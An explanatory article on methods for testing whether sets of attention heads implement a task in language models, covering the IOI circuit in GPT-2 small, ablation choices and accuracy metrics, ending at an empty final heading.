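# Measuring whether a group of attention heads implements a specific task

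## What it means for a group of attention heads to perform a task

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which computations take place inside such a network. They often identify a circuit, which is a subset of the model's components that they claim carries out a given task. Many published circuits consist mainly of attention heads, the units of a transformer layer that move information from some positions in a text to others. But the claim that a group of heads "does" a task can mean several things, and each requires its own test.

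### What an attention head reads and writes

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At every position in the text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token that could come next. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits.

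The residual stream connects the input tokens to the logits and consists of a vector at each token position. Each vector starts as a representation of its token, and every layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and all layers communicate through it. Each layer has attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP works on each position separately, so only the heads carry information across positions.

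A head first decides where to look. It compares a query vector, computed at the position it writes to, with a key vector at that position and each earlier one, and softmax turns the results into attention weights that sum to one. It then takes a value vector from each of those positions, averages them by the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. If xⱼ is the residual stream at position j and Aᵢⱼ the attention weight from position i to position j, the head's output at position i is

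h(x)ᵢ = W_O · Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W_V · xⱼ

where W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. Two other matrices produce the queries and keys, and so fix the weights A. Where a head looks and what it copies are therefore separate questions, and a researcher can study them separately.

Heads are a convenient unit because their outputs add up, so a researcher can replace the output of one head and leave the others in its layer alone. There are also few of them. GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this research, has 144 heads in twelve layers of twelve, plus twelve MLP layers. *MechRL* (2026) counts roughly 32,000 connections between these components, and treats working at the level of heads and MLP layers as a modelling choice. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) instead builds circuits from individual neurons.

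A known weakness of using the head as the unit is that one head can do unrelated work on different text. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied heads of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 on ordinary text. One head, which earlier research had found to measure the width of a line, also links the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. A label such as "name mover" is thus shorthand for what a head does on one family of prompts.

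### What counts as a task

Describing a group of attention heads as one that "identifies the indirect object" is too vague to measure. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a task as a dataset of inputs and reference answers together with a score. Computing such a score requires choosing a distribution of inputs, the token positions to score, and a rule for what counts as a correct output.

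The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The inputs come from 15 sentence templates filled with random single-token names, places and objects. On these prompts, GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentions the correct name a second time, which doesn't change the task for an English speaker, the model gave the wrong name the higher logit on 23.4% of prompts.

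Circuits are also sensitive to the inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automated method to find a circuit in GPT-2 from IOI prompts with two people. The circuit's faithfulness, which measures how closely the circuit alone matches the full model on the task, was 0.07 on those prompts and −0.62 on prompts with three people. Claims about "the IOI circuit" should therefore be limited to the prompt templates on which they have been tested.

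IOI scores the model's prediction only at the last position, where the name should come next. For longer answers, researchers must choose which tokens to score. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, score all of a label's tokens, while *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) scores only the first token of an answer that may list several objects.

The rule for a correct output affects how strict the task is. In IOI, an output usually counts as correct if the model gives the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. GPT-2 small gives the correct name an average probability of 49%, so about half of the probability goes to other continuations. A rule that compared the correct name with the whole vocabulary would be stricter. Some tasks have many right answers. For example, any later year is correct after "The war lasted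 from the year 1732 to the year 17". For subject–verb agreement, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses pairs of sentences, one with a singular subject and one with a plural, and counts a pair as correct only if the model gives the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in both. Under this rule, a model that always favoured "is" would get no pairs right, even though it would get half of the individual sentences right.

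### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues proposed that GPT-2 small solves IOI with a simple algorithm:

1. Find all the names so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

They attributed the task to 26 heads in seven classes. In the table, each head is written as layer.head, with both numbers counted from zero.

| Class | Heads | Position where it writes | Role |
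|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | the token after the first "John" | copies information about "John" one position forward |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | the second "John" | looks back to the first "John" and signals the repeat |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | the second "John" | gives the same signal by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | the last token | steers the name movers away from the subject, "John" |
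| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | the last token | looks at "Mary" and raises its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | the last token | looks at names and lowers their logits |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | the last token | as a group, takes over when the name movers are out of action |

The negative name movers push the model away from the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculated that they make its predictions less confident and so avoid a large penalty when it is wrong. The team found the backup heads through ablation, which means replacing a component's output with a value that carries no information about the current input. Ablating all three name movers at once lowered the model's score by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The boundary of the backup class is partly arbitrary, because the team kept eight heads whose effect passed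 a 2% threshold. These heads also differ in behavior, since four resemble ordinary name movers while head 9.7 writes in the opposite direction.

The circuit also depends on components outside the list of heads. Wang and colleagues kept the MLP layers running in all their experiments, and the model can no longer do the task without the MLPs after the first layer. The claim "these 26 heads perform IOI" therefore means that they perform it with every MLP in place.

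### Five claims about a set of heads

The weakest form of the claim that a set of attention heads performs a task is that the set is sufficient for the task. Researchers test this with a keep-only test, which ablates every head outside the set and scores what remains. The indirect object identification (IOI) circuit kept 87% of the full model's score. A different claim is that the model needs the set. Researchers test this with a knock-out test, which ablates the set and leaves the rest of the model intact. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports both scores for each circuit, calling the keep-only score "faithfulness" and the knock-out score "kill".

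A set of heads can be sufficient for a task without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient. Wang and colleagues give a toy example of the first case, in which a model runs two identical sub-circuits in parallel and answers correctly if at least one of them does. Either sub-circuit is sufficient on its own, but neither is necessary because the model can still do the task with the other. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the second case. The sufficient circuits it found were often large, but ablating just the 20 highest-ranked connections reduced faithfulness to below 0.1 in all four models tested. Those 20 connections were necessary, but they may not be enough to perform the task on their own.

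A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task. Either half of the toy model is incomplete, however well it performs on its own. Researchers can test for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then comparing the two scores. If the circuit is complete, the scores should stay close whichever heads are removed. If the proposed circuit is the first half of the toy model, removing that half leaves the circuit empty, while the full model can still perform the task with the second. The number of subsets to try grows exponentially with the size of the circuit. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, noted that researchers seldom run the test because it takes so much computation, and that no definitive way of verifying completeness had emerged. *Language Model Circuits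 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the term differently, and looks for circuits with high faithfulness and *low* completeness. Its completeness score reflects what the model can still do after the circuit is removed, which makes it closer to a knock-out test.

Minimality requires that the circuit contain nothing the task does not need. The obvious check is to remove one head at a time from the circuit and look for a change in the score, but this can miss heads whose function is duplicated elsewhere. In the toy model, removing either sub-circuit from the pair leaves the score unchanged, although the model uses both. A fair test therefore first removes whatever can compensate for the loss of the head in question. Gao and Gao found this kind of redundancy in a circuit that lets Qwen3-4B, a model of four billion parameters, classify sentences from a few examples. They measured the log-probability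 of the right label minus that of the wrong one, in nats (units of the natural logarithm). Removing any single head from the intact model lowered this difference by at most 0.14 nats, but removing 20 of the "reader" heads together lowered it by 0.74. They did not test individual heads after first removing the ones that could compensate, and they describe populations of heads rather than the list of indispensable heads that a sparser circuit would have.

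None of this establishes that the heads work as described, because two programs can return the same answers by different methods. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) notes that agreement on a single sample gives very limited information about whether circuit and model run similar algorithms. A test of the description has to check something it predicts. According to Wang and colleagues, the S-inhibition heads send a signal that steers the name movers away from "John". To test this, they replaced those heads' outputs in the original run with outputs from altered sentences, in which the signal pointed to the other name. The logit difference (the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John") fell from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model now favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

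The same experiment also tested whether the signal marks a name to avoid or a position in the sentence to avoid. The team changed each without the other and found that the logit difference was about 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is +1 when original and −1 when inverted. Step two of the algorithm therefore depends mostly on position. The evidence is weaker for the duplicate-token and induction heads, for which the team did not have time to run some planned checks.

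A description of the algorithm can remain accurate even when the heads that implement it change. Tigges and colleagues studied how the Pythia models, a family of open models with saved checkpoints, performed IOI over the course of training. Individual heads gained and lost roles, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. However, the effect of one role differs between model families. Heads that lower the logits of repeated words hurt performance on IOI in GPT-2 small but help it in Pythia.

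### The correct answer and the model's own answer

All of these tests need a score, which can measure either accuracy against the correct answer or agreement with the full model's output. If a model answers 90 of 100 prompts correctly, a set of heads that always gives the model's answer, including the ten mistakes, has 90% accuracy and 100% agreement. A set that answers all 100 prompts correctly has 100% accuracy and 90% agreement. The second set is better at the task, but the first is a more faithful account of this model. If the full model is usually wrong on a task, a perfectly faithful set of heads is usually wrong too.

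*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured how matching the model differs from doing the task correctly. It split the test prompts into those the full model gets right and those it gets wrong, then counted how often the circuit picks the same answer as the model in each group. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 IOI prompts. The 26-head circuit agreed with the model on about 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly, but on only 15.2% of its errors. Because there are only two names to choose from, the circuit is correct whenever it disagrees with one of the model's errors. The circuit is therefore right on about 99.4% of prompts and the full model on 99.1%, which makes the circuit slightly better at IOI than the model it is supposed to explain. The circuit's normalized faithfulness, based on the average logit difference, was 0.956, which does not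 reveal how rarely it reproduces the model's errors.

Errors are rare in IOI but can be common in other tasks. The same team tested a small model on a second standard task, predicting the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function, and the full model was wrong on 35% of the prompts. Some evaluations avoid this issue. For example, *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* scores its circuits only on prompts that the model answers correctly, where matching the model and giving the correct answer mostly coincide. A circuit can also exceed the model's score on a graded measure. The largest set that Gao and Gao tested, 189 heads, reached a margin of 0.89 nats on one type of label, compared with 0.55 for the intact model. The larger margin is an improvement if the set is scored against the correct answer, but a mismatch if it is scored against the model.

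Zhang and colleagues found that adding heads to the IOI circuit let it reproduce most of the model's errors that it had previously missed. Their search produced 63 additions, each a head at a particular position in the sentence. On held-out prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on the model's correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points. Some of the added heads take information from the word for the object that changes hands. When the team replaced what those heads took from that word (such as "bone") with what they would have taken from "snack", the prediction changed to the correct name on 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The object therefore has some influence on which name GPT-2 small picks, which the three-step algorithm doesn't account for.

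## Isolating the heads: what is switched off and what replaces it

Attention heads can't run on their own, because each one reads from and writes to the residual stream of a full model. To test a proposed circuit, researchers run the whole model and replace the outputs of some of its components. The score depends on which outputs they replace and what they replace them with.

### Running a model with some heads ablated

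A keep-only test of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has five steps:

1. Run the model on a set of reference sentences and store the output of every head.
2. Start a new run on a test sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".
3. Whenever the run reaches a head outside the circuit, discard its output and add a replacement, based on the stored outputs, to the residual stream.
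4. Let every other component compute its output as usual from the altered residual stream.
5. Read the logits at the last position and compute the score.

A knock-out test follows the same steps but replaces the heads inside the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the model reduced to its circuit as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)) for every a ∉ C

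where x is the input, M the full model, C the circuit, a an activation (any value the model computes along the way) and ã its replacement. The "do" comes from causal inference and means that the researcher sets the value instead of letting the model compute it.

All the replacements happen in a single run, so their effects build up from layer to layer. By layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, most of the head outputs in the residual stream are replacements. The S-inhibition heads still compute, but from different inputs, so their outputs may differ from those in a normal run. A circuit can therefore score badly either because it lacks a head that the task needs or because the replacements change the outputs of the heads it has.

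### What goes in place of a head's output

A simplified example shows how the common replacements differ. Suppose that on IOI prompts a head writes two numbers to the residual stream. The first signals that the next word is a name, and is always 5. The second signals which name, and is +2 for Mary and −2 for John. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, the head normally writes (5, +2). If the reference prompts have Mary and John as the answer equally often, ablation changes this as follows:

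| Ablation | Replacement | What it removes | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | (0, 0) | both signals | nothing |
| Mean | (5, 0) | which name | the signal that a name comes next |
| Resample, from a prompt whose answer is John | (5, −2) | the signal for Mary | the signal that a name comes next, and a false signal for John |
| Optimal | the fixed pair of numbers that disturbs the model's predictions least | which name | whatever fixed signal works best across the prompts |

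Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero isn't a neutral value for a head. Wang and colleagues pointed out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset, and found zero ablation gave noisy results. A related method adds random Gaussian noise to the token embeddings, the vectors that start the residual stream. According to Miller and colleagues, both methods can push activations far outside the range the model normally produces.

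Mean ablation removes whatever varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of reference prompts matters. For IOI, Wang and colleagues took means over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". These sentences have the same form as the test sentences, but no name occurs twice, so there is no single right answer. Ordinary IOI sentences all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated. The circuit would then get part of the algorithm's second step, removing the repeated name, without having to compute it.

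The team also computed a separate mean for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a noun in another, and averaging across templates would mix the two. Every name, place and object in the dataset is a single token, so positions line up within a template. The ablated heads therefore still supply information about the sentence's grammar, including the fact that a name should come next. The circuit's score of 87% measures how well it picks the right name given that information.

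Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its output on one other prompt, instead of an average. The other prompt can be a random one from the dataset, or a partner written to differ from the test prompt only in the details that matter. Researchers also call the paired version activation patching, interchange ablation or counterfactual ablation. Resample ablation keeps activations close to normal, but the ablated heads still carry everything the two prompts have in common.

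Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, describe a case where swapping activations between paired prompts hides part of a circuit. Their models had to continue Python code with either ".add" or "+=", depending on whether a variable held a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair used the same variable name, so the swap never disturbed the components that copy the name to the last position. A test based on such swaps would miss those components, even though the model needs them.

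Gao and colleagues used mean ablation instead, replacing activations with their averages over the model's whole training data. This is still a weaker test than causal scrubbing, in which setting an irrelevant component to any value it takes in the training data must not affect the result. In early experiments, they found that standard much harder to meet. They argue that unusual activations are more likely to lower a circuit's score than to inflate it, and they ran knock-out tests as a further check. Their circuits consist of individual neurons and channels within heads rather than whole heads.

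### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue that replacing an output can do harm in two ways. Deletion removes the original output's information about the prompt, and spoofing gives later layers false information. In the example above, the false signal for John is spoofing. A replacement can also conflict with signals from the intact components, producing a combination that never occurred in training. A researcher who wants to know what a head contributes needs the effect of deletion alone, but the score also includes the effect of spoofing.

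Their solution is to search for the constant that does the least harm. For a component A, they choose

a* = arg minₐ E[ L( M_A(X, a), M(X) ) ]

where M(X) is the full model's prediction on a prompt X, M_A(X, a) is the prediction when A's output is fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. E is the average over the task's prompts. They find a* by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean.

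No replacement that is independent of the prompt can give a lower average loss than the best constant. Zero and mean ablation each use a constant, so this is true of them by definition. Resampling from a random prompt in effect draws a random constant for each test prompt, and the average loss over those draws can't be lower than the loss from the best constant. This doesn't hold for paired prompts, because the partner sentence depends on the test sentence and may contain information about it.

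On IOI, Li and Janson ablated the heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small one at a time. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Since a fixed value carries no information about the individual prompt, they attribute the extra damage from the other methods to spoofing. If they are right, about two thirds of a typical component's apparent importance under mean ablation comes from the replacement rather than from losing the component's function.

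The same difference appears in tests that ablate most of the model. For IOI circuits with 1,000 connections, the lowest loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under paired replacement, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling from random prompts.

Li and Janson also checked the ablation methods against the circuit that Wang's team had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a loss 29% lower than the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer connections than the manual one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson think this favours optimal ablation, because the manual circuit came from a detailed study of the model and ought to do well. However, their argument assumes that the manual circuit is right, which a faithfulness test is supposed to establish.

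Optimal ablation also has practical drawbacks. The best constants depend on which other components are ablated, so methods that examine thousands of candidate circuits can't recompute them each time. Researchers also fit the constants to the task's prompts, so the constants can supply any information those prompts share. On IOI, this includes the fact that a name comes next, but not which name is right.

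### Four directions of testing

With paired prompts, a researcher can also reverse the procedure. The usual tests begin with a clean prompt, on which the model performs the task, and insert activations from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed for the answer. This is known as noising. The reverse, denoising, begins with the corrupted prompt and inserts clean activations. Since either can target the circuit or its complement (everything outside the circuit), Miller and colleagues distinguish four tests:

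| Prompt | Activations inserted | Where | Result if the circuit claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | corrupted | circuit | the model fails |
| Clean | corrupted | complement | the model still succeeds |
| Corrupted | clean | circuit | the model succeeds |
| Corrupted | clean | complement | the model still fails |

Corrupting the circuit on a clean prompt is a knock-out test, and corrupting everything outside it is a keep-only test. Restoring the circuit on a corrupted prompt resembles the keep-only test, since both compare the result with the full model's normal performance. But when the circuit is restored, components outside it remain active, so they can respond to the restored signal and carry it to the output. A keep-only test at the level of connections prevents this, because information from the clean prompt can travel only through the circuit.

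Restoration can also give misleading results for late heads. A name mover's stored output already contains the result of earlier layers' computation, so inserting it can raise the logit of "Mary" even if the proposed circuit omits all the heads that determine which name to copy.

Restoring every component outside the claimed circuit can expose a duplicate mechanism. Suppose a researcher claims that only the first of the toy model's two identical sub-circuits performs the task. Restoring the other components on a corrupted prompt restores the second sub-circuit, so the model succeeds when it would fail if the claim were true.

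In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave Pythia-410M prompts with long runs of the letters B and C. They measured how the relative logits of two answer words changed when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150 and the number of Cs fell to match, then searched for small sets of heads responsible for the change. One test set the heads' outputs to zero. Another, run in both directions, replaced them with their mean outputs at the other letter count to see whether this reproduced the change.

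When the Bs came first, one head was enough to do well on both tests. Zeroing it removed 90.6% of the effect, and the replacement test gave a score of 0.974, where 1 is a perfect match. When the Cs came first, the search selected the maximum of twelve heads. Zeroing them removed 65.5% of the effect, and the replacement score was 0.759. The rest of the model stayed active throughout, so Li and colleagues caution that a good match is "not proof that the selected heads form a sufficient subnetwork".

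### Heads, connections and positions

So far, ablating a head has meant replacing its output for every later component. Researchers call this node ablation, where the nodes are the heads and MLP layers. An edge is the connection from one component to a later one, and edge ablation replaces the earlier component's output only for that later component. Some researchers use separate edges for the inputs to a head's queries, keys and values.

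The distinction matters because a circuit diagram usually specifies how heads are connected. A node-level test of the IOI circuit keeps every connection between its heads, including ones that aren't in the circuit's description, such as a direct connection from the previous-token heads to the name movers.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such extra routes can help. It studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contains five random words followed by a sixth, then some unrelated words, then the first five again, and the model must predict the sixth. An automated method found 75 circuits, each a set of connections among heads and MLP layers.

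The team tested the circuits in two ways. One kept only the selected connections. The other, which they call source-level evaluation, kept all outgoing connections of any component that had at least one selected connection. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher under source-level evaluation, so a high score on that test is weak evidence that the selected connections are enough to perform the task.

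Researchers can be even more selective and ablate individual paths, which are chains of connections from the input to the output, as causal scrubbing does. But the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider such tests impractical in many cases. Wang and colleagues used a more limited method, path patching, to discover the IOI circuit. Path patching isolates a head's direct effect by changing what it sends to chosen receivers while holding the other heads at their original outputs. They then tested the finished circuit by ablating nodes.

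A circuit can also specify the positions at which each head matters. In the IOI circuit, for example, name mover 9.9 is included at the last token but not at the word "store". The circuit contains 1.1% of all head-position pairs. A test that follows this definition also ablates the circuit's heads at every position where they have no role. Other researchers, including Makou and colleagues, either keep or ablate each component or connection at all positions.

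### What the MLP layers contribute

Most tests of attention heads, including those in the IOI study, leave the MLP layers running, so they show at most that the heads suffice given those layers. In a keep-only test, the MLP layers receive an altered residual stream, but they can still transform a head's output and process the information at a position before a head reads it.

Removing MLP layers one at a time can make their contribution look much smaller than it is. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still performed well on IOI when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, even though it fails without the later layers as a group.

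Some methods, including those behind the circuits that Makou and colleagues tested, treat MLP layers as components that a circuit may include or leave out. These circuits' scores aren't directly comparable with those of a heads-only circuit that gets every MLP layer automatically.

### How the IOI score changes with the method

In 2024, Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination of these choices. To see how much the differences matter, they tested the IOI circuit again and varied the method. They used the same basic score as Wang's team, the percentage of the full model's logit difference that remains after ablation. The original test ablated nodes, used means and respected the positions named in the circuit. The new tests gave these results:

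- Ablating edges gave substantially higher scores than ablating nodes. With edges and named positions, the median was well above 100%.
- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. The difference was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Tests that treated all positions alike gave consistently lower scores than tests that used the named positions.
- The score rose steadily with the number of reference sentences behind each mean. Wang's team had used about seven per template, and a mean over so few sentences may still carry traces of particular names.
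- The score was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence ("John and Mary … John") than when it came second.

The order of averaging also affects the score, and results vary widely between individual prompts.

A score above 100% is a mismatch because the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues found the high median for the combination of edges and named positions concerning because this combination best represents what Wang's team claimed about the circuit. They report similar sensitivity for other known circuits.

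Edge ablation cuts more connections than node ablation. As one might expect, it lowered the score in the copying task, but it raised the score on IOI, possibly because some of the connections it cut had been making the model less likely to predict the right name. Whatever the cause, a higher score under a different method doesn't mean that the method was more lenient.

### Whether there is a correct method

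Some of these choices follow from the claim being tested. Miller and colleagues recommend edge ablation for a circuit defined by its connections, and position-specific ablation for a circuit defined at particular positions. They see no general answer for the replacement value, and conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task".

A clear example is a tiny transformer that outputs, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". Its weights come from a known program, so we know how it works. One connection into its attention head supplies only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves this information intact, so the circuit doesn't need to include the connection, but zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include it. Which answer is right depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task.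 The same issue arises when researchers use a known circuit to grade circuit discovery methods.

For IOI, the corresponding question is whether the task includes recognizing that a name should come next. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation if it does and mean ablation if it doesn't. This applies when the mean is taken over IOI-like sentences. A mean over general text would probably also remove most of the signal that a name should come next, since most positions in text don't call for one. A description of mean ablation is therefore incomplete without the reference data.

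Li and Janson do believe there is a best choice, at least for measuring how important a component is. They ask how well the model could perform without the component, and show that optimal ablation gives the best performance of any replacement that ignores the prompt. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their answer holds only for a fixed question and set of prompts. Fitting the constants on IOI sentences would again define a different task from fitting them on general text.

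### Testing with several replacement rules

Since 2025, several studies have repeated their tests with different replacements, sometimes getting the same result each time. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees examples of addition in which every answer is one too high, and learns to continue the pattern. Ablating a set of heads reduced the model's accuracy on this altered task to 0% and raised its accuracy on ordinary addition to 100%, whether the replacements were zeros, means or values specific to each prompt.

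*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) compared methods for finding backup heads in GPT-2 small under four replacement rules (zero, mean, resampling and Gaussian noise). Each method's score is the probability that it ranks a backup head above a head that isn't one. Ranking heads by the effect of ablating each one alone scored 0.603 with zero ablation, 0.753 with mean ablation, and in between with the other two. The paper's own method scored between 0.941 and 0.974 under all four rules, so its advantage doesn't depend on a favourable choice of replacement.

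Keep-only tests appear to be more fragile. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), which looks for heads that help models with low-resource languages, repeated its mean-ablation tests with zeros and found that the keep-only scores became more variable. In one Llama model, a comparison set of heads did very well on the keep-only test for several languages, but knocking it out did far less damage than knocking out the proposed circuit. The study suggests that zeroing the other heads may have helped by removing interference. A high keep-only score would then be weak evidence about the heads that remain.

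*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found even larger differences. It trains models further so that a task depends on a smaller circuit, and takes its replacement values from paired prompts. When it switched to mean ablation, circuits for the Python documentation task had an accuracy of 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B. Comparison circuits that held up under other rules generally kept most of the model's connections. This fits the idea that the choice of replacement matters more when more is replaced, which would also explain why keep-only tests of small circuits are so sensitive. The study uses one rule for all its size comparisons and doesn't claim that its circuits would work with everything else set to zero.

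Other studies limit the problem by keeping the replacement rule fixed or by adding a second one. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* uses the same mean ablation for all its circuits, so differences between the circuits don't come from the replacement. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) relies on zero ablation but repeats its main experiments with mean ablation, on the grounds that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral state.

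Testing with a second replacement rule helps only if the model still performs well enough under it to show a difference. Makou and colleagues searched for circuits separately on rarer and more common words. With resample ablation, the connections found for only one group of words helped slightly more on that group than on the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. With zero ablation, this advantage was at most 1.2 points, and the team concluded that it was probably a side effect of resampling. But zero ablation also reduced the larger models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage to appear.

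## Per-token accuracy

Per-token accuracy is the share of scored token positions at which the predicted token is correct. If P is the set of scored positions across all test prompts, yₚ the correct token at position p, and zₚ(v) the logit that the ablated model gives to token v there, then

accuracy = (1/|P|) · Σₚ 1[ yₚ = arg maxᵥ zₚ(v) ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. For IOI, P contains one position per prompt, the last one. The score is easy to compute, but its meaning depends on which tokens compete with the correct one, which positions count, and what the model has already read when it makes each prediction.

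### Three ways to count a prediction as correct

The formula above measures top-1 accuracy, which compares the correct token with the whole vocabulary. Two common variants are more lenient. The table gives the score random guessing would get under each, using GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

| Variant | A prediction is correct if | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | the right token has the highest logit of all | 1 in 50,000 |
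| Top-k | the right token has one of the k highest logits | k in 50,000 |
| Restricted choice | the right token has a higher logit than every other token on a list of m candidates | 1 in m |

Suppose the model gives "the" a probability of 40%, "Mary" 30% and "John" 1% on an IOI prompt whose correct answer is "Mary". The prediction is wrong under top-1 accuracy, but correct under top-2 accuracy and when the choice is restricted to the two names.

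The intact GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on 99.3% of IOI prompts, but the right name's average probability is only 49%. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35). On a prompt with exactly these average values, the right name, "Mary", would have 49% of the probability, "John" about 1.4%, and all other tokens the remaining half. Restricted-choice accuracy compares only the two names, so an ablation could move most of the probability from both names to "the" and leave the score at 99.3%.

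Comparing the two names is the right test if the claim is only that a set of heads chooses between them. It can't support the stronger claim that the set makes the model output the right name.

### Tasks with several right answers

Top-1 accuracy causes problems when a prompt has more than one right answer. The prompts in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* describe the contents of seven boxes and then changes to those contents. If Box 1 starts with a peach and a later sentence adds a watch, both "peach" and "watch" are correct after "Box 1 contains the". Only one token can have the highest logit, so the top-1 accuracies for the two objects can't add up to more than 100%, even for a perfect model.

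The study therefore set k to the number of right answers, here two, and measured how often each object was among the two most likely tokens. In CodeLlama-13B, it had found one circuit of 106 heads for objects in the initial description and another of 118 heads for objects added later, each with four groups of heads. To test whether matching groups do the same job, the study patched heads from one circuit into the other, one group at a time. Top-2 accuracy was highest for the group that links objects to boxes, although the two circuits have few heads in common in that group. Different heads therefore seem to do similar work there.

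The study also used top-k accuracy to decide how large a circuit should be. In the smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, the first selection of 33 heads for added objects performed too poorly. The team added heads until the circuit's top-k accuracy for the added object reached at least 90% of the full model's, which took 41 heads. This standard is relative, so if the full model scored 70%, a circuit would pass with 63%.

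The full CodeLlama-13B was right on 91% of prompts under a simpler rule that accepts either object as the top token. When it had to list everything in the box, only 19% of its answers were completely correct, because it usually gave only the original objects or only the added ones. A set of heads that had lost all information about added objects could still score perfectly under the simpler rule, but checking each object separately would reveal the loss.

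### Chance levels and ablated baselines

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance when a model chooses between two names, but far better than chance when it chooses among 20 words. An ablated model also doesn't always guess at random, so researchers need to measure the score that remains when they ablate everything. *Circuit Condensation* reports both figures for four tasks in eight models. Its baseline replaces the signal on every connection with the signal from a paired prompt.

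| Task | Candidates | Chance level | Accuracy with every connection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | the two names | 0.50 | 0.485–0.555 |
| Subject–verb agreement | the singular and plural verb forms | 0.50 | 0.150–0.375 |
| Python documentation | four argument names | 0.25 | 0.000 |
| Copying a repeated word | a pool of about 20 words | 0.05 | 0.000 |

When every signal comes from the partner prompt, the model makes the prediction it would make for that prompt. In the agreement task, the partner's subject has the opposite number, so the right verb form for the partner is the wrong one for the test prompt, and accuracy falls well below chance. In IOI, the partner replaces the second "John" with a third name, so nothing in the prompt favors "Mary" over "John", and accuracy stays near 0.50.

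An accuracy of 0.50 can therefore mean different things on different tasks. An IOI circuit with that score has probably recovered nothing. For agreement in GPT-2, where the measured baseline is 0.170, a circuit with that score has overcome much of the misleading signal from the partner prompt.

These baselines replace the signals from both attention heads and MLP layers. If a claim is only about heads, the matching baseline ablates all the heads and leaves the MLP layers running. It measures how much of the score the MLP layers and the replacement values can produce without the proposed set.

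### Supplying the correct earlier tokens

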